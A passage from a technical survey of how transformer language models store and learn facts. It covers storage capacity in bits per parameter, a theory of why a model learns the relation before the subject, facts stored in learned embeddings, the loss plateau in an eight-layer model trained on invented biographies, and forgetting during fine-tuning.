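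The extraction failures in the previous section came from how the model stored the facts, not from a lack of room. The independent attributes of one invented person amount to about 47 bits, and the name and pronoun add about 12, so 100,000 people take roughly 6 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the 124-million-parameter model had about twenty times the room it needed.

Models without MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations. This fits the theorem that attention can store facts by itself. Dong and colleagues found a much lower capacity, but they left untrained MLPs in the model.

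Reducing the precision of each parameter to 8 bits did not lower the model's capacity, while reducing it to 4 bits lowered the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The composition of the training data mattered more. When seven eighths of the training tokens were "junk" text, a model that met each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When every useful text began with a special token, the model stored half as much. A real model may therefore store far less than its size allows.

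### Why the relation comes first

Nichani and colleagues calculate the order in which a model learns, which can't be worked out from a count of bits. To do this, they simplify their model to a single attention head without an MLP, use orthogonal embeddings, and replace the softmax inside attention with the raw scores ("linear attention"). They then analyze its training under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

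Each token z now has an attention score q(z), and gives each answer a an amount of support v(a, z) through the value matrix. The model's score for an answer is the sum of q(z) v(a, z) over the tokens in the prompt, and an ordinary softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training changes the weights according to

$$\dot v(a,z) = q(z)\,G(a,z), \qquad \dot q(z) = \sum_a v(a,z)\,G(a,z)$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. G(a, z) measures how much more often a is the right answer in prompts containing z than the model currently predicts, scaled by how often z appears.

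In these equations, attention and value need each other. If both are zero, neither changes. If both are tiny, each grows in proportion to the other, so together they grow exponentially from a very low start. A lone matrix memory has no such slow start. (*Birth of a Transformer* had earlier used such memories to study how transformers learn synthetic tasks.)

While all the weights are still tiny, the model gives each of the R × D answers nearly the same probability, and G hardly changes. If each relation's answers are equally common, the exponential growth rates are

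$$\lambda_{\text{relation}} = \frac{1}{R}\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{subject}} = \frac{1}{S}\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\left(1-\frac{1}{D}\right)}$$

The fraction in front of each root is the share of prompts that contain the token. The root measures how far the token narrows down the answer. There are many more subjects than relations, so any one subject appears much less often than any one relation, and its weights grow more slowly. Noise tokens carry no information about the answer, so training barely changes their weights.

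Nichani and colleagues ran an example with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation. Each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in a sixteenth. A subject narrows the answer to 4 candidates and a relation narrows it to 8, but this only partly makes up for the subject's rarity. The rates are 0.077 for relations and 0.029 for subjects.

A 2.6-fold difference in the exponent produces a large gap between the weights. All weights in the run start at 0.00001. By this approximation, the relation weights reach about 1 at time 160, when the subject weights are still around 0.0005. The subject weights don't reach about 1 until around time 420.

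### What the model outputs during the pause

The loss in this run starts at log 32 = 3.47, because the model gives each of the 32 answers the same probability. It then drops to log 8 = 2.08 and stays there for a while before falling to zero.

During the pause, the model has learned which answers belong to each relation. When asked for the capital of France, it divides its probability equally among all the capitals, so it gives Paris one eighth. The relation weights have almost stopped changing, since they already predict as well as the relation alone allows. The subject weights could still reduce the loss, but they are too small to have a visible effect. They keep growing at about the same rate, and the loss falls again once they are large enough.

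Nichani and colleagues call this a hallucination stage because the model produces a plausible answer of the right type that is usually wrong. However, its probabilities are not overconfident, since one eighth for each capital is the best possible prediction from the relation alone. The answer looks confident only when a program picks one capital and prints it without its probability.

After the pause, the model reaches the two-list solution described above. Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient flow brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero if the weights start in a certain balance between attention and value. This balance keeps every attention score above zero throughout training, so no token permanently stops contributing. Once the gradients are close to zero, any answer missing from the subject's list or the relation's list must have a probability close to zero, which leaves only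 the right answer.

### A run outside its own theorem

A second theorem covers the order of learning. It assumes that all pairs of subject and relation are equally common and that

$$S \geq 8R\sqrt{2D}$$

The vocabulary must also contain at least $4R\sqrt{2D}$ noise tokens for every position in the prompt. Under these conditions, if the starting weights are small enough, the model's predictions at some point almost exactly match those based on the relation alone, while all subject and noise weights are still close to zero. The theorem doesn't establish how long this state lasts.

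For 4 relations and 8 answers, the condition requires 128 subjects. The run has only 16, so the theorem does not apply to it. The run also starts all weights at the same value instead of in the balance the theorem requires. The starting weights in the proof are far smaller than 0.00001. For 32 answers, they are below $e^{-10^{18}}$, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

The run shows that the relation can come first under much weaker conditions than the proof needs, so it is not a test of the theorem. The proof probably needs stronger conditions because it uses the actual growth rate for relations but only an upper limit of 2/S for subjects. In this run that limit is 0.125, which is above the relations' rate of 0.077, so it cannot rule out that the subjects come first, even though their actual rate is only 0.029.

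If we compare the actual rates, relations grow faster whenever

$$S > R\sqrt{\frac{D-1}{R-1}}$$

With 4 relations and 8 answers, this requires only 7 subjects, and there must be at least 8 for every answer to be used. The estimate assumes very small starting weights and evenly distributed answers, and nobody has proved it as a theorem. It also predicts that the order can reverse. With 8 subjects, 16 relations and 8 answers per relation, the subject weights would grow faster. The loss would then pause at log 16, and a question about the capital of France might get "the euro" as its answer. Nichani and colleagues also warn that the middle stage may look different if subjects don't greatly outnumber relations.

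Real data have far more subjects than relations, which favours learning the relation first. They also differ from this task in many other ways. For example, some facts appear more often than others. Nichani and colleagues repeated the run with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings, and the model again learned the relation's answer set well before it could use the subject. A later section describes a similar pause in an eight-layer model.

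### What is possible and what training reaches

The capacity and training theorems apply to different models. The capacity theorems show that weights storing the facts exist for a model with overlapping embeddings and about as few parameters as possible. The training theorems assume orthogonal embeddings, which need a separate dimension for each token. In the run, the subjects, relations, answers and end marker take up 53 dimensions before counting the noise tokens, so the value matrix has at least 2,809 entries for 64 facts. Nobody has proved that gradient descent on a whole one-layer transformer reaches the capacity limit.

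For a memory trained by itself, the gap is smaller. One gradient step is enough for the linear memory, as described earlier. Gradient descent can also find an MLP memory of the required size if the training problem is simplified until it is convex, so that it has no false minima. But these results assume that the memory already receives the right inputs, and in a transformer, attention has to learn to supply those inputs while the memory is being trained.

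Experiments suggest that ordinary training stores facts more efficiently than the theorems guarantee. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the MLP that Nichani and colleagues construct as the number of facts times the twelfth power of a logarithm, while the theoretical minimum has only the first power. For a million facts, the eleven extra powers amount to a factor of more than a trillion, so the theorem shows how size grows with the number of facts but not how large any real model would be.

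Dugan and colleagues remove the extra powers with a different design. The first part turns each subject into a short code, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. A random matrix then expands the code into a full-sized output vector. Random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so the right answer still scores highest. Each entry of the code requires about two parameters per fact, and the total number of parameters matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor, as long as the answer vectors aren't too close together.

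In their experiments, the older construction needed between 5 and 150 times as many parameters as this design, which in turn needed about 20 times as many as MLPs trained by gradient descent. When Dugan and colleagues kept the two-part design but trained both parts, it needed only about 4 times as many as those MLPs. Part of the advantage of training therefore comes from better codes and a better way of expanding them, but no theorem explains why gradient descent finds such compact solutions.

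Six of the same researchers narrowed the gap in *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which calculates the weights by least squares from the actual subject and answer vectors instead of using gradient descent. The resulting MLPs still need 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones.

Storing more facts in an MLP can also make them harder to use. Dugan and colleagues placed MLPs that already stored facts inside one-layer transformers, froze them and trained the rest of the model to look up the facts. To check that the transformer used the MLP, they swapped in one that held different facts and tested whether the answers changed to match. The transformers passed with over 99% accuracy, but only after several changes to the standard architecture, such as removing the connections that carry a layer's input past it. A preprocessing step that let an MLP store more facts also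 lowered the share of those facts that the transformer could retrieve.

Garcia and colleagues trace the problem to attention, which never delivers exactly the vector under which the MLP stored the fact. It always mixes in some of the irrelevant tokens, and the more of them the prompt contains, the further off the vector can be. An MLP that gives the right answer for every exact subject vector, but only by a tiny margin, can still fail on the inexact vectors that attention delivers. In their experiments, the transformer's accuracy stayed low after the MLP had stored all the facts, and rose only when the right answers led by a clear margin. They prove that one layer can have such a margin and still store F facts with on the order of F log F MLP parameters, provided the errors from attention stay below a certain limit.

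## Facts stored in learned embeddings instead of the MLP

The theorems in the previous section keep the embeddings fixed, but real models also train their embeddings and can store facts there. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can store each subject's answers in that subject's embedding. The MLP then contains no facts and only selects the answer for the relation in the prompt.

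The task has N subjects and R relations, and the answers come from the same N entities. Each relation pairs subjects with answers at random, and no two subjects share an answer within a relation. Because all the relations draw on one set of answers, the two-list method would fail here.

### One person and two relations

Suppose again that Ada was born in Paris and works in Tokyo. Each city gets a short code made of ones and minus ones, say (1, −1) for Paris and (1, 1) for Tokyo. Ada's embedding has a block for each relation and a spare entry at the end:

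$$\text{Ada} = (\underbrace{1, -1}_{\text{birthplace}},\ \underbrace{1, 1}_{\text{workplace}},\ 0)$$

This is the sum of one vector for Paris as a birthplace, (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), and one for Tokyo as a workplace, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). A relation's embedding is zero except in the spare entry, which holds the relation's number (1 for birthplace, 2 for workplace).

Attention gives both tokens equal weight, and the value matrix doubles the result, so the last position receives their sum. For Ada's birthplace, that is (1, −1, 1, 1, 1). The MLP now calculates a penalty for each block. If the spare entry holds the number $j$, the penalty for block $\ell$ is $2|j-\ell|$, which is zero for the right block and at least 2 for every other. It then replaces each entry $x$ of the block with

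$$\text{ReLU}(x - \text{penalty}) - \text{ReLU}(-x - \text{penalty})$$

With no penalty, this returns $x$. With a penalty of 2 or more, both terms are zero, because $x$ is always 1 or −1. The birthplace block therefore stays (1, −1), the workplace block becomes (0, 0), and adding the blocks gives the code for Paris. If the spare entry holds a 2, the same steps give Tokyo.

Ben, who was born in Tokyo and works in Paris, has the embedding (1, 1, 1, −1, 0), and the same MLP answers both questions about him. Adding another person takes one more row in the embedding table and no change to the MLP. (Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version without an MLP, in which R attention heads do the selecting.)

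### Where the storage went

With more answers, the codes have to be longer. Ravfogel and colleagues show that N codes of length $6\log_2 N$ exist in which the dot product of two different codes is at most three quarters of a code's product with itself, so the right answer always scores highest. One block per relation and the spare entry give an embedding dimension of

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1 = O(R \log N)$$

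The MLP's width grows at the same rate. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six entries to each block.

This bound is for a single embedding, but the table has N of them, so it contains about $6NR\log_2 N$ numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions. The construction moves the storage into the embedding table rather than eliminating it. It is also somewhat wasteful, since with 4,096 possible answers it uses 72 entries per fact, while 12 bits would identify the answer.

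Storing facts in learned embeddings saves computation, because a model multiplies each token by all the weights of an ordinary MLP but reads only one row of the embedding table for it. Some recent large models take advantage of this saving. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module that looks up learned embeddings for short sequences of tokens, and a 27-billion-parameter model that includes it.

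### What gradient descent finds

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Models with learned embeddings and at least 128 dimensions recalled every fact, for every number of relations. With the input embeddings frozen at random values, models needed 512 dimensions to recall every fact when there were 16 relations.

For 16 relations, the theorem's formula gives 1,153 dimensions, nine times as many as sufficed in training. Even 64 dimensions gave 99% accuracy. The construction uses only ones and minus ones and keeps the relations in separate blocks, but a trained model can use other values and overlapping blocks.

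By a rough estimate, the MLP can't have held all these facts. At 128 dimensions it has about 131,000 weights, and the 65,536 facts amount to roughly 690,000 bits. Storing them there would take more than 5 bits per weight, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2.

The growth rates also differ as predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of relations at 8, varied the number of subjects N from 128 to 32,768, and looked for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, each doubling of N added a roughly constant number of dimensions. With frozen embeddings, the dimension grew in proportion to N when the MLP's width stayed at 64, and in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ when the width was four times the dimension. In both frozen cases, the number of MLP weights grew in proportion to the number of facts, as expected if the MLP has to store them.

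One of three tests of how the trained models store the facts was a linear readout, which used one matrix per relation to turn a subject's embedding into its answer's vector. Each matrix was tested on subjects left out of the fitting, and the readout was almost perfect whenever the model had enough dimensions. Because the facts are random, the answer for a new subject must come from that subject's embedding. With frozen embeddings, the readout did no better than chance.

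The swap test uses the same matrices to find the smallest change to a subject's vector that replaces its answer for one relation. The model usually gave the new answer, while its answers for the other relations stayed the same. This shows that the model uses the information the readout finds. The researchers tried several versions of each change and reported the best, so the scores show that a clean swap exists but don't show that it is easy to find.

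In the last and most direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained MLP, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated the embeddings from which the readout matrices would produce the new answers. Without further training, the model answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy. An MLP that had stored the old facts would have scored at chance, and the MLPs in the models with frozen embeddings did score close to chance.

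### Mistakes when there is too little room

If the embedding is too small for separate blocks, the answers for different relations have to overlap, and the MLP can no longer separate them cleanly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by sorting the errors of undersized models with 16 relations. The last column of the table shows the share of errors in which the model gave an answer for the right subject but the wrong relation. If errors were random, this share would be 0.37%.

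| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Right subject, wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

With 48 dimensions, the model gave an average probability of 36% to the right answer and 34% to the same subject's other answers combined. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

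The main error here would be to answer a question about where Ada was born with the city where she works. This is the reverse of the errors during the pause that Nichani and colleagues describe, when a model has learned the relation but not the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues compare the errors here to a language model confusing one capital city with another, but that comparison fits the pause better.

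### Signs of the same structure in pretrained models

Evidence that language models encode facts linearly predates this theory. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Sharma et al., 2023) approximated the steps from a subject's internal vector to the model's output with one linear map per relation. For almost half the relations, the map matched the model's answer more than 60% of the time.

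Ravfogel and colleagues tried to predict the answer's output vector directly from the subject's vector in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They covered 42 relations about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. At the best layer, the answer's first token ranked highest in the whole vocabulary for 58% to 66% of held-out facts about people, depending on the model, and for 33% to 46% of facts about films.

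Real facts are easier to guess than random ones, which makes results on them harder to interpret. On a separate dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the probes identified the languages a person speaks about 85% of the time, but the place of birth only 30% to 35% of the time in two Llama models. A person's name often indicates which languages they speak, so some of the success may come from patterns shared across names. Ravfogel and colleagues compare their probes with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, which doesn't rule this out. They also made no swaps in these models, so the evidence is only correlational.

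The input embeddings contain less of this information than the middle layers. Averaged over the five models, the probes for people scored 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale that gives 1 for ranking the answer first, ½ for second and so on. Geva and colleagues had also found that a subject's input embeddings in GPT-2 and GPT-J held some of its attributes, but far fewer than its vectors in higher layers. If early MLPs add the answers, the facts are in the MLP weights even though the subject's vector has the predicted structure.

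A one-layer model has no earlier layers to do this. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained one on 184,000 sentences about the same real-world entities, it memorised 99.4% of a sample, and a linear readout recovered 71% of the answers from the input embeddings. In a similar run where each entity had its own token, the readout recovered over 97%.

### Questions that take several steps

Suppose Ben's wife is Dora and Dora's mother is Eve. A model can find Ben's wife in Ben's embedding, but the embedding doesn't contain his wife's mother. With $R$ relations, there are $R^k$ questions of $k$ steps about each subject. For 16 relations and four steps, there are 65,536 questions about Ben alone, the same as the number of single facts about all 4,096 subjects.

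Ravfogel and colleagues construct two models that answer such questions directly and one that writes out the intermediate answers, a method known as chain of thought:

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every step in the MLP | $k$ | $O(k + \log N + \log R)$ | $O(NR)$ |
| Store the answers to all $k$-step questions in the embedding | $k$ | $O(R^k \log N + k)$ | $O(R^k \log N)$ |
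| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | $O(R \log N + k)$ | $O(R \log N)$ |

They also prove that a model answering directly can't avoid both costs. Let W be the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights, and D the number in one embedding. There are $(N!)^R$ possible sets of facts, and at least $(N!)^{R-1}$ of them can be told apart by their $k$-step answers. A model that can represent any of these needs

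$$W + ND + RD \geq (R-1)\,N\log_2(N/e)$$

A further bound accounts for which embeddings the model can read. When the model answers a question about Ben directly, it looks up Ben's embedding but not Dora's, so anything about Dora that Ben's embedding leaves out has to come from the weights. For embeddings of intermediate size, the best known construction still does not match this bound.

Writing out the steps removes the trade-off because the model looks up a new embedding each time. It reads "Dora" from Ben's embedding and writes it down. "Dora" is now a token in the text, so the model can look up Dora's embedding and find Eve there. Each embedding has to contain only its own subject's direct answers, however long the chain. (A later section takes up reasoning as an aid to recall in large models.)

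In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, one-layer models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect up to four steps and 16 relations. Without the steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps or relations grew, and nearly every setting failed when the embeddings were frozen. The lower bounds do not explain why the direct models failed, because they are below zero for every multi-step setting in this experiment, even if each coordinate holds only one bit. More likely, these models failed because they had only one layer, while the direct constructions need one per step, or because training did not find a solution.

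### Embeddings that reflect a whole network of facts

Learned embeddings can also help with long chains whose steps nobody writes out. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained transformers on graphs in which thousands of separate paths lead from one central node (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025). The model memorised every link between neighbouring nodes. For three quarters of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the node at the far end. The researchers then tested it on the remaining paths, where a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

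The models did far better than chance on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, and in some cases reached 100% accuracy. A model that stored each link separately would have to follow up to ten links backwards without writing out the intermediate steps, which is thought to be very hard to learn. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, the same transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. With trainable embeddings, the embeddings of nodes on the same path moved close together, so the model could find the first node by its nearness to the last.

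They call this geometric memory, a term that Ravfogel and colleagues adopt for their own mechanism. But in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, Ben's embedding contains only Ben's direct answers, while in the path graph, a node's embedding also reflects its relation to nodes many links away. This is possible because the graph has a simple overall shape. Random facts with many relations have no such shape, so the path result doesn't contradict the trade-off for several steps.

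It is also less clear why the path geometry forms. Nodes moved into place even when the model trained only on single links, not on paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that the same small networks could store the links one by one, which took about two training steps instead of a hundred or more and needed at most about twice the space. In one small network at a low learning rate, embeddings that started with small values led to a geometric solution, while large starting values led to a table of separate links.

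### What fine-tuning could do with such facts

In the hand-worked memory, fine-tuning on Ben could change the answer about Ada. If each person's facts are instead stored in a separate input embedding, a training step on Ben doesn't change Ada's embedding, apart from any weight decay, because her name isn't in the prompt. The step still changes the MLP that selects answers for everyone. This could make the answers about Ada worse, but it could also help. If the MLP learns to respond to a new question wording from examples about Ben, it might do the same for Ada. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that fine-tuning could extract a fact when a linear probe could read it from the person's name. Ravfogel and colleagues don't test new wordings, however, because they give each relation a single token.

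Their frozen-MLP test suggests that a developer could add facts by changing embeddings alone. But they calculated those embeddings from the readout matrices and the full list of each subject's new answers. Fine-tuning on one new fact would have to change one answer without changing the other 15 in the same embedding. In the models whose embeddings had been frozen during the original training, they also retrained the subject embeddings on the new facts, and accuracy recovered in some settings. This shows that gradient descent can store facts in the embeddings, but the test doesn't measure extraction because the model had trained on every fact in it.

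In a larger model with Engram-style lookup embeddings, calculating the embedding changes worked better on paraphrases than fine-tuning the embeddings. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced facts by changing only these embeddings. Fine-tuning them directly gave the new answer for 99.0% of the prompts used in the edit, but for only 59.1% of paraphrases. The embeddings belong to short sequences such as "of Alex", so a different word before the name leads to a different embedding. The paper's own method works out what the looked-up vectors should contribute across several wordings, then solves for all the embedding changes together, and it reached 97.0% on paraphrases. Both methods scored 85.2% on unrelated facts, close to the 86.8% before editing, while a standard fine-tuning baseline fell to 43.8%.

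Limiting which stored vectors can change also reduces forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one MLP in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million vectors and taught the model 1,000 new facts. When they updated only the 500 vectors most specific to each batch, the model's score on a separate set of questions dropped by 11%. The scores of comparison models without the table dropped by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. Updating every vector that a batch used still caused serious forgetting, so the table alone was not enough.

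Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained a model in the order that developers normally use, first on all the links and then on path questions. The model reached high accuracy on paths it had never seen, so fine-tuning could use the geometry that had formed earlier. With further fine-tuning, the accuracy soon collapsed.

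## An eight-layer model watched while it learns

The pause that Nichani and colleagues proved for a one-layer model also appears in deeper transformers with ordinary training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of 64,000 invented people and measured its knowledge of them throughout training. The model has 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings. A standard run takes 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person.

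### A measure that needs no questions

Allen-Zhu and Li tested extraction by fine-tuning their model on questions, which would take too long to repeat at dozens of points during training. Zucchet and colleagues instead changed the biographies so that every sentence gives the full name and the relation before the answer, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". A model can then predict "Shanghai" only by recalling it. The attribute loss is the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of each answer, then averaged over the six answers in a biography.

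The model never sees the same biography twice, because a program generates each one with the sentences in random order and one of 25 templates for each attribute. For every person, the researchers hold back five of the 25 templates at random and measure the loss on those. The model has seen these templates used for other people but never for this person. The loss therefore shows whether the model can recall a fact in a new wording, which is a weaker test than extracting the fact with a question. But the biographies have the full names, rewording and shuffling that made facts extractable in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so facts that pass this test could probably be extracted with questions too.

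A model that has learned the possible answers for each relation, but nothing about individuals, does best by giving those answers equal probability. Its loss is then the logarithm of the number of answers, which is 4.6 for 100 majors and 6.7 for 800 cities. Zucchet and colleagues call the average of this loss over the six attributes the no-knowledge baseline, and it is about 6.8 for their lists. The loss can fall below the baseline only if the model has learned information about individual people, while a higher loss means that it gives too much probability to wrong answers.

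### Three phases

In the very short first phase, the model learns which answers go with each relation, and the loss falls to the baseline. The loss stays there through a long second phase, with accuracy close to zero. In the third phase, the model gradually learns the facts about individual people, and the loss falls again.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases when they varied the learning rate, weight decay, batch size or number of people, used models of up to 400 million parameters, or replaced attention with a recurrent network. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes the same order in Pythia models. By the plateau, these models have finished learning the template tokens, while the subject tokens are only starting to change.

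The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. Zucchet and colleagues considered whether the weights were near a point where the loss is almost flat in every direction, or whether the model needed several biographies of the same person before it could detect that the answers are tied to the name. They took the near-linear growth as support for the second explanation.

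However, the one-layer theory predicts the same growth from the first explanation alone. With S subjects, the subject weights in Nichani and colleagues' equations grow at a rate proportional to 1/S, so they take time proportional to S to become large. Those equations use the average loss over all the facts at once, so this delay doesn't come from the model accumulating evidence. The near-linear growth therefore fits both explanations and isn't evidence for one over the other.

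### Borrowed attention

To find out what changes during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved it at several points. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but replaced its attention weights with those that one of the saved models computed for the same text. Everything else in the new model trained normally. If the attention weights were slowing learning, better ones should speed it up.

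The new model had no plateau when it was given the reference model's attention from after the plateau. Attention from earlier points helped less, and most of the improvement came from changes in attention during the plateau. The reference model's attention was therefore improving while its loss stayed flat.

Attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was an exception, because the new model learned more slowly with it than with attention from an untrained model. At those steps, the reference model is learning which answers go with each relation, and it attends mostly to the words that express the relation. Its attention to the name, measured just before the first token of the answer, drops during the first phase and then rises throughout the plateau. Learning the relation first can therefore delay learning the subject. Nichani and colleagues' theorem doesn't include this effect because it uses linear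 attention, where raising one token's score doesn't reduce attention to the others as it does in softmax attention.

Zucchet and colleagues explain the delay by the way errors travel back through the network. In an eight-layer model, the first attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token, the MLPs there look up facts about the person, and attention in the last layer passes the relevant one to the position that predicts the answer. In the notation of the one-layer model, if $g$ is the gradient of the loss at that last position, the part that flows back through the value matrix to position $i$ is

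$$\alpha_i V^\top g$$

A name that receives 1% of the attention gets 1% of the correction it would get with full attention, and the rest goes to words unrelated to the person. The MLPs at the name therefore learn very slowly. As attention moves to the name, they receive a stronger and cleaner signal.

The patching experiment is good evidence that attention limits the speed of learning, since it changes only the attention weights. The evidence for the specific circuit is weaker, because it consists of averages of how much attention the name receives. As Zucchet and colleagues point out, these averages don't measure what the value matrices do with the attended tokens.

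*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that slow learning of attention was also a main cause of plateaus in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, and that intervening on attention changed how long the plateaus lasted.

A simpler model shows why attention takes so long to form. In Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues' *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), the model reads T random vectors of dimension d and has to apply a fixed matrix to the last one, ignoring the others. Let $w$ measure how far the model has learned the matrix, and $\Delta a$ how far the attention score of the last vector exceeds the other scores. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

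$$\dot w = \frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt d\,T}, \qquad \dot{\Delta a} = \frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

At first only $w$ can grow, and it grows slowly because the relevant vector gets just $1/T$ of the attention. Attention can't improve until $w$ is above zero, because attending to a vector the model can't use doesn't help. After that, growth in $w$ and improvement in attention speed each other up. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt d$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and simulations match this closely. A two-layer transformer trained with Adam also had longer plateaus for longer texts and larger dimensions, though with different exponents.

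In this toy model, the weights start learning slightly before attention does, but in the biography experiments, attention seems to form before the MLPs store facts. Both results can hold if a little knowledge about some people is enough to start moving attention towards names, and most facts enter the MLPs only afterwards.

### Uneven data and a warm-up

If attention to names works for everyone once it has formed, a model could learn it from a few people it reads about often. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by choosing the $i$-th person with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$, everyone appears equally often. At $\alpha = 0.7$, with 64,000 people, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest.

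The plateau was shortest for exponents between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. Larger exponents lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people who dominated the data. The toy model has the same benefit from repetition. If the relevant vector is one fixed vector with probability p and random otherwise, the plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

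In 64 dimensions, repeating one vector in half of the examples shortens the plateau to about a quarter of its length, even when the test contains no repeated vectors. The model quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector. This draws attention to the right position, which helps the model learn the rest of the matrix.

After the plateau, uneven data slow learning because the rarest people take longest to learn. The exponent that gives the lowest final loss therefore depends on how much of training the plateau takes up. This exponent was higher with more people or fewer training steps.

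A warm-up avoids most of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues first trained the model on a subset of the people, so that attention to names formed quickly, and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the model's final accuracy was 94.9%. Training only on a smaller group worked less well. A model trained on 83,000 people for the whole run learned 97.7% of their facts, or 63.3% of the facts about all 128,000.

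This helps explain the celebrity effect that Allen-Zhu and Li found. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than the rest, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done with their celebrities, they got a benefit similar to that of the power-law distribution. But faster attention must be only part of the cause, because it doesn't explain why the model stopped memorising single biographies in ways that didn't rely on the name.

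### Confident errors about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also measured the loss on 16,000 people who appear in none of the training biographies. A well-calibrated model's loss on these people would stay at the baseline of 6.8. The loss does stay there during the plateau, but it rises above the baseline soon after the model starts learning facts about the people in its training data, because the model now gives confident wrong answers about people it hasn't seen.

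Unlike the evenly spread guesses on the plateau, which Nichani and colleagues call hallucinations, these errors come from probabilities that are themselves wrong.

We would expect an associative memory to make such errors. The names come from lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames, so a stranger shares at least one name with roughly 200 of the 64,000 people. If similar names have overlapping vectors, the memory returns a mixture of those people's answers, and one answer may stand out by chance. Zucchet and colleagues haven't tested which people influence the answer about a stranger. They found that the model was less confident about strangers than about people in its training data, so its confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is a guess.

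### Fine-tuning on new people

The trained model was then fine-tuned only on biographies of new people, at a low, constant learning rate. Its knowledge of the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. The loss on the original people rose to near the baseline, but accuracy stayed above zero, so the model retained some of their facts. With longer fine-tuning, it learned the new facts.

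The attention weights hardly changed during fine-tuning, contrary to Zucchet and colleagues' first suspicion that the new names had disrupted attention and left the old facts in the weights but out of reach. The researchers then trained an MLP with 256 hidden units and no attention to map 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible answers. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it also lost the old pairs quickly and learned the new ones slowly.

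The update rule for the hand-worked memory corrects confident errors most strongly, which suggests why the damage comes so early. If the model confidently answers "Tokyo" for a stranger who comes from Paris, the step strongly pushes down "Tokyo" along the stranger's vector. This weakens the right answer for anyone from Tokyo whose vector overlaps with the stranger's. If the model started out calibrated, the same step would spread a smaller correction over many cities.

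The MLP experiment shows that this kind of forgetting doesn't require attention, but the small MLP was much closer to its storage capacity than the transformer. Its 8,192 pairs amount to about 1.2 bits per weight, while the facts about 64,000 people amount to less than a tenth of a bit per transformer parameter. The transformer had plenty of room for the facts about both groups, but still lost the old ones. Stable attention weights also don't rule out changes in the value matrices, which can store facts too.

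Replay helped only in part. When Zucchet and colleagues mixed biographies of the original people into fine-tuning on 4,000 new ones, the model recovered many of the old facts and ended with a smaller loss on them, but the initial drop remained. (A later section covers the theory of replay.)

Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen did not cause the sudden loss of older knowledge. During pre-training, 8,000 of the 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the others. The model knew these common people well and got about half of the facts about the other 120,000 right. Fine-tuning raised that share to nearly 70%. The MLP again behaved in a similar way. Adding to partly learned facts is much safer than adding new people, even though both change the same weights.

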